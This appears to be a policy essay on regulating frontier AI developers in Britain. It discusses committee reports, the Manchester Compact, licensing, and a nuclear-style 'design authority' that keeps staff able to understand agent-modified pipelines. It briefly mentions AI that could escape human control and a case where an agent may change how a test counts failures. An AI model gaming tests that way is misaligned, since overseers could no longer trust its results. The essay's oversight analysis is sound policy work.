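In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, the Joint Committee on Human Rights (2026), made up of MPs and peers, called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. It objected that powerful developers can pass liability to the businesses that use their models, and argued that responsibility should rest with those best able to prevent harm. The committee's summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), proposes "due diligence" duties for every company in the supply chain and prior approval for high-risk systems. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*, reports that the committee would also prohibit very powerful AI that risks causing widespread,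 serious harm, including AI able to escape human control.

Due diligence could include checking that staff understand what they approve. The committee made a similar point about automated decisions when it said that the mere presence of a "human in the loop" does not amount to meaningful human involvement. An executive who approves a model based on an agent's summary is present in the loop but not meaningfully involved.

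Two months later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in British AI safety law, including independent verification of safety claims, controls on training and internal use, evidence of safety before release, and a power to halt deployment. None concerns a developer's own competence. The MPs did say that managing AI safety depends on the government assembling the right skills, and a similar requirement for developers seems a natural addition.

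The prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement called the Manchester Compact on 30 November. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims: AI that people can control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and AI that does good rather than harm. The first includes being able to "tell when it is going wrong and step in", which requires somebody to understand the system well enough to notice, but the proposal does not specify who that would be.

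Burnham also told MPs that the independent experts might be "embedded within the AI labs", according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). An expert who worked alongside the engineers would be well placed to see whether they understood their agents' work or merely approved it.

Legislation may take a while. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles first and that the government has set no timetable for a bill. In its reply to the human rights committee on 20 November, the government emphasised the role of existing regulators.

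| Rule or proposal | Documents | Named responsibility | Demonstrated understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Yes, including reasons for key design choices | Yes, for managing severe risks | No, though officials can ask questions |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Only a description of internal governance | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | Only a description of internal governance | No |
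| Human rights committee's AI bill | Yes | Duties on companies according to their role | Not directly, but prior approval could include it |
| Business committee's proposals | Yes, including evidence before release | A duty on the developer to prevent harm | Not directly, but independent verification could test it |
| Manchester Compact | Yes, about risks and incidents | Not specified | Not directly, but embedded experts could test it |

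### Proposals to license or supervise the company

The business committee suggested a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, which comes closer than the other British proposals to making them duty holders in the nuclear sense. A developer could not meet this duty just by filing a report. If a model caused harm, a court or regulator would presumably ask what the company had known and whether it had enough competent people to know more.

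Others have proposed licences. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart and colleagues argued for safety standards, registration and reporting, and suggested licensing the development or deployment of frontier models as one way to enforce them. Anderljung later helped lead the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter, which does not require a licence. Also in 2023, the American senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed that an independent body license companies only if they maintained programmes for risk management, testing, data governance and incident reporting. Congress did not adopt the plan.

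Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan suggested in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that rules should apply to a company based on its characteristics, such as how much it spends on AI research, rather than on whether a particular model crossed a threshold of computing power. Their proposal is mainly about whom to regulate, but it would suit a requirement for a design authority, which belongs to a company and outlasts any single model.

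A regulator with licensing powers could adapt condition 36 with few changes. A developer would have to keep enough competent people to stay in control of its training pipeline, and assess how any significant change to its organisation would affect safety before making it. Moving the review of reward code from engineers to agents would count as such a change. The developer could still do it, but would first have to show who would understand the code afterwards.

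### Models change much faster than reactors

One objection is that the nuclear requirements suit machines that last for decades. A developer might replace a model twice before it had finished documenting the first version and training successors for its specialists. Sizewell C waited almost four years for its site licence, and a frontier developer could not stop work for that long.

However, a nuclear site licence applies to the company and the site. Once licensed, the company makes most changes under its own arrangements, and the regulator steps in at agreed points. A frontier developer could likewise demonstrate its capability once and then face periodic inspections, without asking permission for every model. The shareholders' agreement and the ownership of the land also caused much of the delay at Sizewell C, and these have little to do with how fast a design changes.

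Design knowledge also goes out of date sooner when the design changes quickly. Suppose a company's staff understand 90% of its training pipeline. Each week, agents replace 5% of the pipeline, spread evenly over the parts staff understand and the parts they don't, and staff study only a fifth of what is new. After one week, staff understand 95% of what they did before plus a fifth of the new 5%, or 86.5% of the pipeline. After *n* weeks the share is 20% + 70% × 0.95ⁿ, which falls to about 38% after half a year. At a nuclear plant where 5% of the design changed each year, the same decline would take 26 years.

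In the long run, the share of new work that staff study matters more than the pace of change. If they studied four-fifths of it, they would still understand about 83% of the pipeline after half a year. The calculation is crude, since some parts matter far more than others and people forget, but it suggests that a fast-moving company needs a design authority at least as much as a slow one.

Developers carry over code, data and assumptions from one model to the next, so some knowledge of the old model remains useful, which weakens the objection. For example, Anthropic carried over to Claude 4 the mistaken assumption that safety training on conversations would be enough.

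### The science is not settled

AI developers have no equivalent of the accepted physics on which reactor engineers can base their calculations. Rough (2026), in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing, notes continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, reports that the directors of the AI Security Institute wrote to Burnham in November that there are "no known methods" for making sure a model consistently acts as its developers intend.

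A rule that developers must understand their models could therefore go wrong in two ways. If the regulator applied it strictly, nobody could release a frontier model. Under looser enforcement, companies would learn to give fluent explanations that no one could check, and the public might feel safer than it should.

This is a good reason not to expect a nuclear-style safety case for a frontier model, but a weaker reason to drop the requirement for a design authority. Even without a theory of neural networks, a design authority can know what the company tried, what the tests measured and which questions remain open. In the release case, it would not need such a theory to find out whether an agent changed how a test counts failures.

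British nuclear licensing also began before the science was complete. In October 1957 a reactor at Windscale caught fire while its operators were heating it to release energy stored in its graphite, a process they only partly understood. When Parliament passed the first nuclear licensing Act in 1959, engineers still had much to learn about how graphite behaves in a reactor. But they could study graphite samples in a laboratory and use the results to predict what a whole reactor would do. It is much less clear that experiments on small AI models will ever give developers the same confidence about large ones.

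ONR's guidance partly allows for novelty. ONR expects closer supervision where the hazard is greater, and its work on AI in nuclear plants suggested extra protection during early operation. A frontier developer following the same approach would set tighter limits on what a new model may do while staff understand it poorly. For instance, the developer might block the model's access to training code for the first month.

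### Would it be slow and expensive?

The UK government's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, led by the economist John Fingleton, reported in November 2025 that Britain had become the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear power stations. It blamed overlapping regulators, excessive caution and a habit of putting process ahead of results, and made 47 recommendations. Anyone who wants to copy part of the nuclear regime has to explain why AI companies would not end up with the same costs.

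Guidance on design authorities could easily add to paperwork and delays, even if it were not binding. A cautious AI company might respond by writing a 50-page justification for every small change, which agents would produce quickly. Engineers would then have even less time to study the changes themselves. The extra process could also delay improvements that make a model safer.

The taskforce's criticisms apply more to paperwork than to competence, though, and the government's reform plan still expects duty holders to understand their own safety cases. A company that understands its design can argue that a precaution is unnecessary, but otherwise it may have to accept whatever its consultants recommend. Better in-house knowledge might therefore save money as well as cost it, although the evidence from the Astute submarine programme is stronger than any yet available for AI.

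ONR also asks a company to show that it can perform a function, and sets no minimum number of staff. At the invented company with 2,000 changes a week, reading the important changes and sampling the rest took nearly five engineers' time. Anthropic could easily staff that, but a firm of 30 people would struggle. A regulator could limit the burden by exempting smaller developers, as California does with its revenue threshold, or by asking less of them, as ONR does for operators of small reactors.

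This flexibility creates uncertainty. The World Nuclear Association's task force complained that operators do not know how much design knowledge is enough, and an AI developer would have more reason to complain because it would have no earlier cases to follow. A regulator could help by publishing examples of questions that staff should be able to answer, such as why a reward changed and what evidence would justify reversing it. Companies would then prepare for those questions, so inspectors would need to ask about different changes at each visit.

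### Who could enforce it?

A nuclear site cannot move abroad, but an AI developer can train its models in one country and sell access to them in another. The business committee points out that firms based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, beyond Britain's legal reach. Britain could make sales in its own market conditional on a developer's competence, much as the EU attaches duties to models on its market. But that would give it little control over a model that a Californian company used only internally to build the next one, and staff are most likely to lose track of the design when models are used this way.

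Models with downloadable weights are an even poorer fit. The Ministry of Defence can withdraw a reactor from service if its design authority finds a fault, but a developer cannot recall weights that thousands of people have copied. The developer's design authority would have to do most of its work before release and set a higher standard for approval, because it would have little power to correct a mistake afterwards.

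The regulator would also need people who can tell a good answer from one that only sounds plausible. The AI Security Institute has much of this expertise but no legal power to compel answers, and it competes for staff with the companies it tests. If it borrowed engineers from those companies, it would face the same difficulty as a Ministry team that relies on Rolls-Royce to explain the company's own calculations.
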